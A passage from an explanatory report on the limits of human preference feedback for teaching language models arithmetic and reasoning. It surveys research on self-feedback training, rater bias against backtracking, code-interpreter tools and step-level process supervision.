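A smaller experiment changed the source of the preferences while keeping more of the set-up fixed. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) started with two instruction-tuned models: a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and Google's Gemma 2 2B.

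In one version, the researchers trained each model against URM, an existing reward model. In another, they used no human labels or answer key. Each model wrote ten answers to every training question, and the researchers ranked them by the model's confidence in the final answer, measured as the gap in probability between its first and second choices for each token, averaged over the answer. They used these rankings either to fit a reward model or to train with DPO.

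The table shows accuracy and calibration error on GSM8K. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, so lower is better.

| Further training | Qwen accuracy | Qwen calibration error | Gemma accuracy | Gemma calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.9 | 85.6% | 12.2 |
| Existing reward model (URM) | 46.8% | 51.2 | 82.4% | 17.8 |
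| Own confidence, reward model | 58.6% | 41.9 | 88.1% | 12.5 |
| Own confidence, DPO | 50.7% | 38.2 | 84.7% | 17.4 |

Training with URM as the reward model made both models less accurate and worse calibrated. Training with a reward model fitted to the models' own confidence made both more accurate and left calibration almost unchanged. URM nonetheless better predicted which answers human annotators preferred on RewardBench, a test for reward models. A reward model's agreement with people on a fixed set of answers is evidently a poor guide to how training with it will affect accuracy and calibration.

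In the last row, DPO used the same confidence rankings as the successful version, but accuracy fell slightly for both models, so the gains should not be credited to the labels alone. The models are also small and the problems easy, and van Niekerk and colleagues did not include a version with fresh human comparisons.

Taken together, the published scores suggest that the answer depends on the labels:

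- General human preferences, as in GPT-4, left maths scores about where they were while harming calibration.
- Human marking of maths answers may have helped a little.
- Pairs built to contrast strong reasoning with weak reasoning helped clearly.
- An existing reward model applied to arithmetic did harm.

Comparisons can therefore help teach maths, but the largest gain came from pairs that no person judged. None of these developers ran the cleanest test of the human contribution, which would be to have hurried people label a set of pairs, label the same pairs with an answer key, and train identical models on the two sets of labels.

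### What a ranking leaves out

Even if raters never made mistakes, human comparisons wouldn't be guaranteed to work just as well, according to the theorem by Zhao and colleagues introduced in the first section. They reach this result by treating training as an election in which the questions are the voters and the model's strategies for answering are the candidates. Each question ranks the strategies by how well they answer it.

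This version of their small example uses illustrative numbers. A model has three strategies and can't tell three kinds of question apart in advance, so it must use one strategy for all of them. Each entry is the quality of the resulting answer, from 0 to 1.

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total quality | Points from rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
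| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

On each question, the best strategy gets two points, the next gets one and the worst gets none. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that earlier research had shown to be equivalent to standard RLHF. Strategy A wins with four points, although C gives much better answers overall. C comes second every time, losing to A by 0.1 on the first two questions and beating it by 0.9 on the third, but the rankings don't show the size of these gaps.

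A better method of learning from rankings doesn't avoid the problem. To prove this, Zhao and colleagues group together questions that look alike to the model and give each group a different best strategy. Whatever mix of strategies the trained model uses, it must neglect at least one group's best strategy. They then choose quality scores so that using the best strategy makes a very large difference for the neglected group and hardly any for the others. The rankings are the same as they would be if the neglect mattered less, so no method that uses only rankings can distinguish the two cases.

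Zhao and colleagues measure the loss by dividing the best quality the model could have reached by the quality it does reach. Because of the square-root bound given in the first section, a model with a hundred times as many strategies has a guaranteed worst case about ten times as bad.

Random disagreement among raters avoids the problem if it follows the Bradley–Terry formula in the first section. But Zhao and colleagues also consider a version of that formula in which the odds of preferring one answer to another equal the ratio of their qualities. Raters then choose an answer of quality 0.9 over one of 0.1 as often as they choose 0.09 over 0.01, so we can't tell from their votes which question has more at stake. The worst case is even more severe under this version, and grows in proportion to the number of strategies.

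The theorem assumes that training only chooses among existing strategies. This is a strong form of the elicitation view, which Lambert doubts. The theorem also assumes that there are too many possible questions for the model to learn the best strategy for each one, and that raters supply only rankings. Finally, it assumes that quality comes in degrees and that the goal is the least favourable of those that fit the rankings.

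The assumption about degrees doesn't hold for long addition, so letting raters declare ties can work there. Suppose C gets all three questions right, A gets the first two and B gets only the third. Raters who care only about correctness declare a tie whenever two answers are both right or both wrong. If a win over each rival is worth one point and a tie half a point, the reliable strategy, C, now wins with 4.5 points, while A gets 3 and B gets 1.5.

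A few numerical scores would also help when quality comes in degrees. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the loss below a fixed ratio for any number of strategies. The number of scores it uses grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. The simplest such score is a mark of right or wrong.

### Why comparisons might discourage checking

Real raters often choose between two correct answers, as the LMArena votes showed, and those choices can cause the compromise problem again, even for sums. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is why RLHF has done little to improve reasoning. Their main example is backtracking, in which a model stops to recheck a step it may have got wrong.

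Researchers found that the vast majority of backtracking in DeepSeek-R1's answers to ten maths and logic problems corrected no error. But a model can't easily tell beforehand which of its steps are wrong, so it has to backtrack often to catch the few that are. A rater who sees one answer at a time mostly sees backtracking that corrects nothing.

In the experiment described in the first section, Gemini 2.0 Pro judged pairs of correct answers using either long instructions modelled on those for InstructGPT's raters or a short request to pick the better solution. The table shows how often it chose the answer without backtracking, for problems from MATH and from LiveBench, a mixed benchmark that includes logic puzzles.

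| Pairs compared | Instructions | LiveBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest with backtracking, shortest without | Long | 52% | 78% |
| Longest with backtracking, shortest without | Short | 70% | 94% |
| Shortest of each kind | Long | 56% | 72% |
| Shortest of each kind | Short | 70% | 78% |

The judge's bias against backtracking is clear on MATH but weak on LiveBench under the long instructions, where it still chose backtracking 41% of the time. The bias mostly remains when the shortest answer with backtracking is compared with the shortest without it, so length alone probably doesn't explain it. But the instructions may have encouraged it. The long version listed avoiding overly long or rambling answers as a way of being helpful, and the short version said that both solutions were correct, which removed the main reason to value a check.

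Because both answers were always correct, the experiment also leaves out the problems on which backtracking rescues an answer. A rough calculation shows how much those might matter. Suppose a direct strategy gets 70% of problems right, and a checking strategy gets the same problems right plus another 20%. Raters choose the direct answer three times in four when both are right, choose the right answer 74% of the time when only one is, and toss a coin when both are wrong. The share of votes for checking is then

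0.7 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.37

Checking loses the vote even though it gives the right answer far more often. Even raters who always recognised the right answer would give checking only about 43% of their votes. If raters instead declared a tie whenever both answers were right, and each tie counted as half a vote, checking would win with 55%.

Zhao and colleagues suggest telling raters not to penalise backtracking, even when it proves unnecessary. This requires the developer to know in advance which habits are worth protecting. Olmo 3's developers in effect had that knowledge when they chose long reasoning traces from a strong model as the preferred answers. Training on those comparisons raised both models' AIME scores.

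## Handing the calculation to a calculator or a program

A model that is bad at addition can still get a sum right by passing the numbers to a program that adds them. Raters then don't have to spot wrong sums, and the model doesn't have to get better at arithmetic.

### How a model uses a tool

A language model only produces text, so other software has to act on what it writes. The usual arrangement works like this:

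1. The model writes its answer until it reaches a step that needs calculating.
2. It writes a calculation or a short program between two agreed markers.
3. When the closing marker appears, the surrounding software pauses the model and runs the program in an interpreter, which is software that executes code.
4. The software inserts the result, or an error message, into the text.
5. The model continues from there, and may write another program.

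*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of an error that the tool would have prevented. A school problem asks how much a customer pays for a $140 bag after a 5% discount. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, correctly reasoned that the customer pays 95% of the price and answered $133. When the researchers changed the price to $3,921,772.0722, Codex reasoned the same way but did the multiplication without a tool and answered $3,730,654.0682, which is almost $5,000 too high.

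With a tool, the model could write this instead:

```
price = 3921772.0722
discount = 0.05
answer = price * (1 - discount)
```

The interpreter returns 3725683.46859, and the model copies that into its answer. The plan is the same either way, but a program now does the multiplication.

### From a calculator to a program

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K, found that its models often made mistakes in calculation. The researchers therefore gave the models a calculator. They annotated the worked solutions used for training by repeating calculations inside double angle brackets, such as 12 × 8 = 96 in a problem about sharing out cookies. Models trained on these solutions learned to write the brackets themselves, and during testing the calculator's result replaced the number the model would have written.

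All the models in the study could use the calculator, but a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters still solved only 20.6% of the test problems. This suggests that in 2021 the main obstacle was working out what to calculate. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that a model trained this way would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80%. This was far too pessimistic, since GPT-4's base model scored above 80% within two years.

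Gao and colleagues had the model write the whole solution as a Python program, which the interpreter ran once, at the end. Their prompt contained a few example problems, each with a program that solved it. They tested this on GSM8K and on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K in which they replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. All the results in the table are for Codex.

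| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Reason in words | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Write a program for the interpreter | 72.0% | 61.2% |

Writing programs added 6 points on the ordinary problems and 38 on those with large numbers. These gains required an interpreter to run the programs. When Codex had to predict the result of its own program, it solved only 23.2% of the GSM8K problems. The method also depended on the model's coding skill. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-001, solved 26.5% by reasoning in words and 8.6% by writing programs.

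The GSM-Hard result probably overstates the method's accuracy, because Gao and colleagues used the method to produce most of the answer key. Where a program had solved the original problem, they reran it with the new number and recorded the output as the correct answer. Some of the altered problems also make no sense, such as one that asks how many of 75 cars are yellow when 9,318,738 of them are red.

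Arithmetic errors explain much of the gap. Gao and colleagues compared 25 of the model's solutions in words to the large-number problems with its solutions to the original problems, and the reasoning was nearly identical in 16. But arithmetic errors can't explain why the programs' score fell from 72.0% to 61.2%, because an interpreter multiplies seven-digit numbers as reliably as single digits. Either the large numbers also disrupted the model's planning or the answer key contains mistakes.

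### Skipped calls and copying mistakes

In the addition experiment by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was far more accurate than any of the models without it, although they show this only as a curve, with no exact figure. The model usually wrote a short Python script to add the two numbers. It still made errors, either because it didn't use the tool or because it copied the result incorrectly.

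Suppose a model calls the tool on a fraction q of sums, copies the result correctly with probability c, and gets a fraction m of the other sums right. Its overall accuracy is

q × c + (1 − q) × m

If q is 98%, c is 99% and m is 50%, accuracy is about 98%, so about one sum in 50 is wrong even though the interpreter's arithmetic is always correct.

These errors are much easier to catch than a missed carry. A rater who can see the script only has to check that the model ran it and that the answer matches the output. Software can do both checks automatically, or show the user the interpreter's output directly so the model doesn't have to copy it.

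### Training a model to call the tool

A tool also changes what training has to achieve. As the first section explained, preference feedback can't do much for an answer that the model almost never produces. But a model that almost never adds two 300-digit numbers correctly may still call a calculator fairly often. Suppose it calls one on 10% of attempts, and raters prefer answers with a visible calculator result by 3 to 1. By that section's formula, ideal training with β = ¼ would raise that share to 90%. Raters can reward the visible call without checking any digits, and using the calculator makes up for the model's inability to add such numbers reliably.

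That calculation is hypothetical. The best-known training of this kind uses an answer key instead of raters. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at ByteDance in two stages. They first had a model replace the manual calculations in written maths solutions with code and its output. They discarded any solution with a wrong final answer and trained Qwen to imitate the rest. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, Qwen could run code while solving problems. It received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the known one and −1 otherwise. The researchers gave no reward for writing code or for code that ran, hoping this would discourage reward hacking.

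The table shows average accuracy over 32 attempts at each problem from two years of the AIME competition. The version without code also began by training to imitate solutions written only in words.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | not reported |
| Imitation of solutions with code | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without code | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning, with code | 67.0% | 49.3% |

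The version with code reached these scores after 400 training steps, while the version without code trained for 1,080. During reinforcement learning, the answers from the version with code became about 40% shorter, and the model learned to recover from some mistakes. In one solution, the interpreter reported that a function was undefined, and the model wrote a corrected program, although no training example had explicitly taught it to fix code.

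Feng and colleagues describe this as learning when to call the tool, but by the end of training nearly 98% of answers contained code. The model may have learned to use code on almost every competition problem, so the result doesn't show that it would skip the tool when code is unnecessary.

Besides improving arithmetic, a program can also help by searching through many possibilities. Feng and colleagues illustrate the danger of numerical errors with a problem that asks for the largest four-digit number for which changing any one digit to 1 gives a multiple of 7. Before reinforcement learning, the model worked in words and answered 5624. Afterwards, it used a program to search for solutions and found the correct answer, 5694. The first answer does have the required property, since 1624, 5124, 5614 and 5621 are all multiples of 7, but it isn't the largest number that does. A calculator would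 not have revealed this mistake, whereas a program could try thousands of numbers.

Other researchers have since trained models in similar ways. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) cites work in which rewarding correct final answers improved tool use and mathematical reasoning.

### What a tool doesn't repair

A calculator can't help if the model sets up the wrong calculation. In another of Gao and colleagues' examples, a bakery makes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and takes back 6 unsold loaves from a shop. A model reasoning in words calculated 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The arithmetic is right, but the model should have added the returned loaves, which gives 74. A program with the same mistake would also return 62.

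If a model sets up a fraction s of problems correctly and gets a fraction c of those calculations right, its accuracy is s × c. A perfect tool raises c to 100% but doesn't change s. With s at 75% and c at 60%, the tool raises accuracy from 45% to 75%, and more calculating power can't raise it further.

In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether models can set up a calculation and whether they can carry it out. One problem is to find how much Weng earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour. To test calculation, they gave the model the expression 12 × (50/60) and asked for its value. To test set-up, they asked for the expression but not the value, or replaced the numbers with letters and asked for a formula.

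Without a chain of thought, the models were much worse at calculating than at setting up problems. The table shows how many percentage points a chain of thought added, on average, for four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

| Task | Gain |
|---|---|
| Solve the whole problem | 62.8 |
| Calculate a given expression | 58.7 |
| Write the expression with numbers | 17.6 |
| Write the formula with letters | 6.7 |

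When models like these answer without reasoning, their wrong answers are often calculation slips that a tool could prevent. But the models also made mistakes in setting up the problems. Llama 3 8B wrote the right formula for only 45.7% of the problems with letters, and Qwen2.5 32B for 76.8%.

When models reason before answering, set-up errors can outnumber calculation errors. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) reports a manual check of wrong answers to word problems in Emirati and Jordanian Arabic. The most common error was misinterpreting the problem, for example by misreading a percentage or a word like "double". Models also made calculation errors, such as giving 175 + 140 + 280 as 695 instead of 595. Some of the apparent set-up errors were reasonable readings of ambiguous questions.

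Medical calculations show why different errors need different remedies. A model must recall the right formula, find the patient's values in the notes and do the arithmetic. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) found that giving a model the formulas virtually eliminated errors in recalling them. With the best prompt, 18% of its answers were still wrong, mostly because it extracted the wrong values or calculated imprecisely. A calculator would address the imprecision, but it wouldn't correct a blood test result taken from the wrong hospital stay. Training may help more with such errors. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) reports that combining medical prompts with reinforcement learning greatly reduced the use of wrong formulas and also reduced extraction and calculation errors.

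A program can also give the right answer to a problem without justifying it. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) chose 1,000 competition problems for which code was useful but not sufficient, and tested seven models on them with and without a code interpreter. Code raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. The effect ranged from a gain of 19.3 points for OpenAI's o4-mini to a loss of 1.3 points for GPT-4.1-mini.

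The researchers then had GPT-5 look for errors in the reasoning behind correct final answers. With code, mistakes in algebra and arithmetic became less common, but faulty logic and unsupported assumptions became more common for nearly every model. In one solution, the model searched numerically for the minimum of an expression and reported the smallest value it found, without proving that no smaller value existed.

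This is useful evidence of a shift in errors, but it probably exaggerates how much reasoning suffers in everyday use. The researchers chose problems likely to expose the fault, and the judge was a language model. The judge also preferred Claude Opus 4's reasoning in 58.6% of comparisons when the model had code. A search can also be a valid proof if it covers every case. A program that tries every four-digit number establishes which is the largest with a given property, but testing the first thousand whole numbers doesn't prove a claim about all of them.

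Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also used preference training to discourage this kind of shortcut. They built pairs of solutions with the same final answer, in which the preferred solution used code to support a derivation and the rejected one used code in place of a derivation. After DPO on these pairs, GPT-4.1 left out fewer of the steps in the reference solutions, and GPT-5 preferred the trained model's reasoning to the original model's in 58.2% of comparisons. Accuracy rose from 27.0% to 27.6%, a gain of six problems that could easily be chance. No person judged the pairs, but the experiment suggests that comparisons can teach a model how to use a tool even when they barely improve its accuracy.

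### Does it matter if a model can't add unaided?

For someone who just wants a correct total, it hardly matters whether the model or a program does the arithmetic. Accountants use spreadsheets, and nobody takes this as a sign that they don't understand accounts. No amount of training is likely to make a language model as dependable at long addition as a one-line program, which takes almost no computing power to run.

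Bie and colleagues accept that tools could probably fix the errors they found, but they consider this irrelevant to their argument. They study addition because its errors are easy to see, and they argue that today's models have other weaknesses that nobody can fully anticipate. They doubt that fixing each weakness as it is found would lead to reliable general-purpose systems.

This objection is weaker against a code interpreter than against a calculator, because an interpreter can handle any task that the model can express as a program. It is much stronger for reasoning that the model can't easily turn into code. Missing a carry and missing a case in an argument may both come from failing to follow a long procedure reliably. If so, an interpreter would hide the first failure and leave the second in place. A shared cause is plausible, but the addition experiment doesn't test for it.

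Some arithmetic ability also helps a model check the tool. If the program for the discounted bag multiplied the price by 0.05 instead of 0.95, the interpreter would return about $196,089 with no error message. A model that could estimate the answer would have reason to recheck the program. Small models may benefit more widely, since *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (2025) reports that practicing arithmetic improves their mathematical reasoning in general.

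Tools also fail to fix some errors that look purely computational. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) tested models on predicting the output of computer programs. A tool resolved 58% of the failures that the researchers had attributed to computation. Testing a model only with tools doesn't show how it will perform when it doesn't call one, so developers should also publish its scores without tools.

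## Asking people to mark each step of a solution

Checking a calculation with a calculator doesn't show whether it fits the problem, but a person reading the solution may notice when it doesn't. In process supervision, people mark each step as right or wrong. If they can do that well, preference feedback fails on reasoning at least partly because it has people choose between whole solutions instead.

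### A right answer reached by a wrong step

In one GSM8K problem, Julia rows a leaking boat to shore. The boat takes in 2 litres of water for every 10 feet she rows. She rows 20 feet in 16 seconds, the shore is 64 seconds away, and the question is how much water the boat takes in. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, reprint a language model's solution, which runs roughly like this:

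1. Julia rows 20 feet in 16 seconds, which is 1.25 feet per second.
2. The distance to shore is 64 × 1.25 = 80 feet.
3. The boat takes in 2 litres for every 10 feet.
4. So for every 10 feet, it takes in 2/10 = 0.2 litres.
5. Over 80 feet, it takes in 80 × 0.2 = 1.6 litres.
6. Final answer: 16.

The answer is right, because 80 feet is eight times 10 feet and 8 × 2 = 16. But step 4 is wrong, since 0.2 litres is the amount for a single foot. Step 5 then multiplies incorrectly, and the final answer does not match its result.

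| Kind of feedback | What it records about this solution |
|---|---|
| Preference | Better or worse than some other solution |
| Outcome supervision | Correct, because the final answer is 16 |
| Process supervision | Steps 1 to 3 correct, step 4 wrong |

If the other solution in a pair ended in 1.6, a rater would reasonably prefer this one, and training would then make both the right answer and the faulty fourth step more likely. Raters can label steps without comparing two solutions, so a bad argument can't be rewarded just for being better than another bad one.

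Step labels also make wrong solutions more useful. Lightman and colleagues point out that most of a model's attempts at hard problems contain a mistake somewhere, so labeling another attempt "wrong" adds little information. Marking the first error shows where the solution failed and that the steps before it were correct.

Developers use such labels to train reward models. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines an outcome reward model as one that predicts whether the final answer is correct, and a process reward model as one that predicts whether each step is correct given the steps before it.

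### The first comparison, on school problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome and process supervision on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. For outcome supervision, the model saw five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and learned from those that reached the known answer. For process supervision, it learned to imitate solutions that people had written out in full.

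During testing, the model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. The final answer was either the most common one or the winner of a vote weighted by a reward model's scores. People then checked the steps of 200 solutions from each version that had correct final answers.

| Training | Choice of answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Most common | 23.5% | 19.8% |
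| Imitation of full solutions | Most common | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of full solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of full solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training gave similar numbers of right answers, but with outcome training, many more of those answers were reached through a wrong step. That would matter to a pupil who is trying to learn the method, though it may not matter to someone who only wants the answer.

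The table provides less evidence about the value of human step marks. To train the process reward model, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Replacing the outcome reward model with this one cut the share of flawed solutions from 4.4% to 3.5%, a difference of about two solutions in a sample of 200. Most of the improvement came from imitating full solutions and from using a reward model of either kind.

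The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps by itself. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally, and warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

The process reward model also helped the system decide when not to answer. When the system skipped the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, its error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

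The figures for wrong steps are rough because raters disagreed about them. Two raters gave the same verdict on 87% of the solutions, but most solutions were sound, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough. In one published example, a rater marked a blank line as the error in a solution the researchers thought was fine.

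### PRM800K and the choice among 1,860 solutions

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in 2023 with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. They tuned GPT-4's base model to write solutions to MATH problems one step per line, and hired people to label the steps. The labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was acceptable but made no progress, and negative if it was wrong or unreasonable. For most of the project, they stopped at the first negative step.

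The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers first marked the steps of 30 test solutions, and the researchers admitted only those whose marks matched the researchers' own at least 75% of the time. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each round of work and removed labellers whose work fell too far in quality. Unlike InstructGPT's raters, these labellers had the specific job of finding invalid steps.

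For labeling, the researchers mostly chose solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model, because the reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In later tests, they estimated that this made each label worth about 2.6 times as much as one on a randomly chosen solution.

The process reward model gives each step a probability of being correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so one low-scoring step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. If all ten steps of a solution score 0.98, the solution scores 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. If one of them scores 0.1 instead, the solution's score falls to about 0.08. Using the lowest step score instead of the product worked almost as well.

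For each of 500 test problems, the researchers had the model write 1,860 solutions and let a reward model choose one. The process reward model chose a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and the process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions. It also led on exams that were too recent to be in the model's pretraining data, where each method had 100 solutions to work with:

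| Exam | Questions | Most common answer | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the kind of label might not explain the whole gap. To test this, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on identical solutions and changed only the labels. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large process reward model supplied the labels instead. Step labels worked better than outcome labels at every amount of data. A small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which may be why the DeepMind study found so little difference.

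This is good evidence that people can give useful feedback on reasoning. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from marking steps, because the labellers also knew the correct final answer, which ordinary raters usually don't. None of these studies separated the two effects, which an experiment could do by giving similar people the same solutions and answer key, then asking some to choose between solutions and others to mark steps.

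The 78.2% also measures how well the reward model selects among solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left the model that wrote those solutions unchanged. For one trigonometry problem, only 0.1% of its attempts were right, or about two in 1,860, and the reward model still picked a correct one. If the model tried only once, it would still get that problem wrong almost every time.

In the published examples, the process reward model rejected a solution that divided 91 by 3 and got 31, but it missed a subtler error in a probability problem. In that problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. For each colour Alice might move, the solution counted only one way for Bob to return that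 colour, but he would have two balls of it among his six. The solution therefore gave 1/6 instead of 1/3.

### Step labels without people

Human labels are expensive, so researchers soon looked for a way to produce them automatically. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, judged a step by whether a model could still reach the right answer from it:

1. Take a solution up to and including the step in question.
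2. Have a language model finish the solution eight times.
3. Compare each final answer with the answer key.
4. Mark the step correct if at least one of the eight is right. This is a hard label. A soft label records the share that are right, such as 3/8.

They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way and trained process reward models on them. Unlike Lightman and colleagues, they then used one of these models in reinforcement learning, giving a reward after every step. The table shows how often Mistral 7B, a small open model, got problems right in a single attempt.

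| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Outcome reward model | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Process reward model | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Step rewards therefore improved the model itself, but only by about two points more than outcome rewards. No one marked the steps, but the method needs a known final answer for every problem.

Comparisons can also be made between individual steps. Using DPO to train against a whole wrong solution can make its correct opening steps less likely, along with the mistake. A step-level pair avoids this by giving both versions the same correct opening. For Julia's boat, both would begin with steps 1 to 3. The preferred version would continue with "0.2 litres for every foot" and the rejected version with the original step 4.

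*MDPO* (Lin, 2025) combined whole-solution pairs with pairs of this kind. Software built all 30,000 of them. Some targeted steps after which a model's success rate dropped, and others targeted calculation errors that GPT-4 had found and corrected. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2 7B. Step-DPO is an earlier method that compares single steps, and SimPO applies nearly the same training formula as MDPO to whole answers.

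| Further training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 54.2% |
| DPO, whole answers | 81.9% | 54.6% |
| SimPO, whole answers | 82.1% | 54.9% |
| Step-DPO | 82.1% | 55.1% |
| MDPO | 83.4% | 56.5% |

Whole-answer comparisons barely helped, and MDPO helped a little. MDPO's lead over SimPO on MATH is 80 problems out of 5,000, so the formula probably explains little of the gain. MDPO's training data also included extra problems with harder numbers, which could account for some of the gain. These results suggest that finer comparisons are better, but they don't show a large effect.

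### What the automatic labels get wrong

The hard label can be wrong because a model can sometimes reach the right answer from an incorrect step. Step 4 of the boat solution is wrong, but the model went on to give the right answer. If even one of eight continuations did the same, the hard label would mark the step correct. It would also mark a correct step wrong if the problem were so hard that all eight continuations failed.

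If each continuation independently has a probability p of reaching the right answer, the chance that the hard label marks the step correct is

1 − (1 − p)⁸

If the model recovers from a wrong step on an easy problem 20% of the time, that step is marked correct 83% of the time, while a correct step on a hard problem is marked correct only 34% of the time if the model succeeds from there 5% of the time.

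Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how much this matters. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, made by Alibaba, on step labels from different sources. They tested each version on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts had marked the first error, if there was one. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors, and is low if either accuracy is low. They also had each version choose the best of eight solutions to each problem from seven benchmarks.

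| Source of step labels | Solutions | ProcessBench score | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were clearly the best for locating errors, although there were far fewer of them. They covered only MATH problems, but they also had an advantage on olympiad problems. On GSM8K, the newer labels from continuations did better than the human labels.

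The last column gives a different ranking, and none of its figures beats the 66.2% from taking the most common answer. This is because the best-of-eight test grades only final answers. A reward model is not penalized for giving the boat solution a high score, while one that rejects it may choose a wrong answer instead. Zhang and colleagues also found that several public process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so these models were mostly scoring the answer rather than the process.

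Lucky answers are common enough to distort such tests. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, report how often a solution with a correct final answer contained a wrong step:

| Source of problems | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8% |

The solutions came from Qwen and Llama models available in 2024, so the rates may be lower for current models. The trend is still a reason for caution about outcome supervision, because checking only the final answer lets through more bad reasoning as problems get harder.

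*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that earlier research had never formally defined a correct step, and proposes a definition under which any solution with an incorrect step must end in a wrong answer. This makes the mathematics easier, but it rules out cases like the boat solution, which contains an incorrect step and still reaches the right answer.

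Automatic labels improved once researchers combined two methods of producing them. Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions for which the continuations and a language model's judgement agreed on where the first error was, discarding about 60% of the data. Their final reward model, trained on such labels, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a model trained on human labels, though theirs learned from a larger dataset. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 when asked to find the first error. By early 2025, people therefore no longer had a clear advantage at this task, at least judging by human labels from a 2023 dataset.

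The quality of step labels still matters, whether people or models produce them. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on pseudo-labels did very poorly on ProcessBench. The Qwen team's reward model, trained with large-scale step supervision, had the best overall result.

### Solutions that correct themselves

In most of these methods, people stop marking at the first error, partly because later steps can be hard to judge. If a solution calculates x = 2 when the correct value is 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong value, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to call it correct. Stopping early also saves labour.

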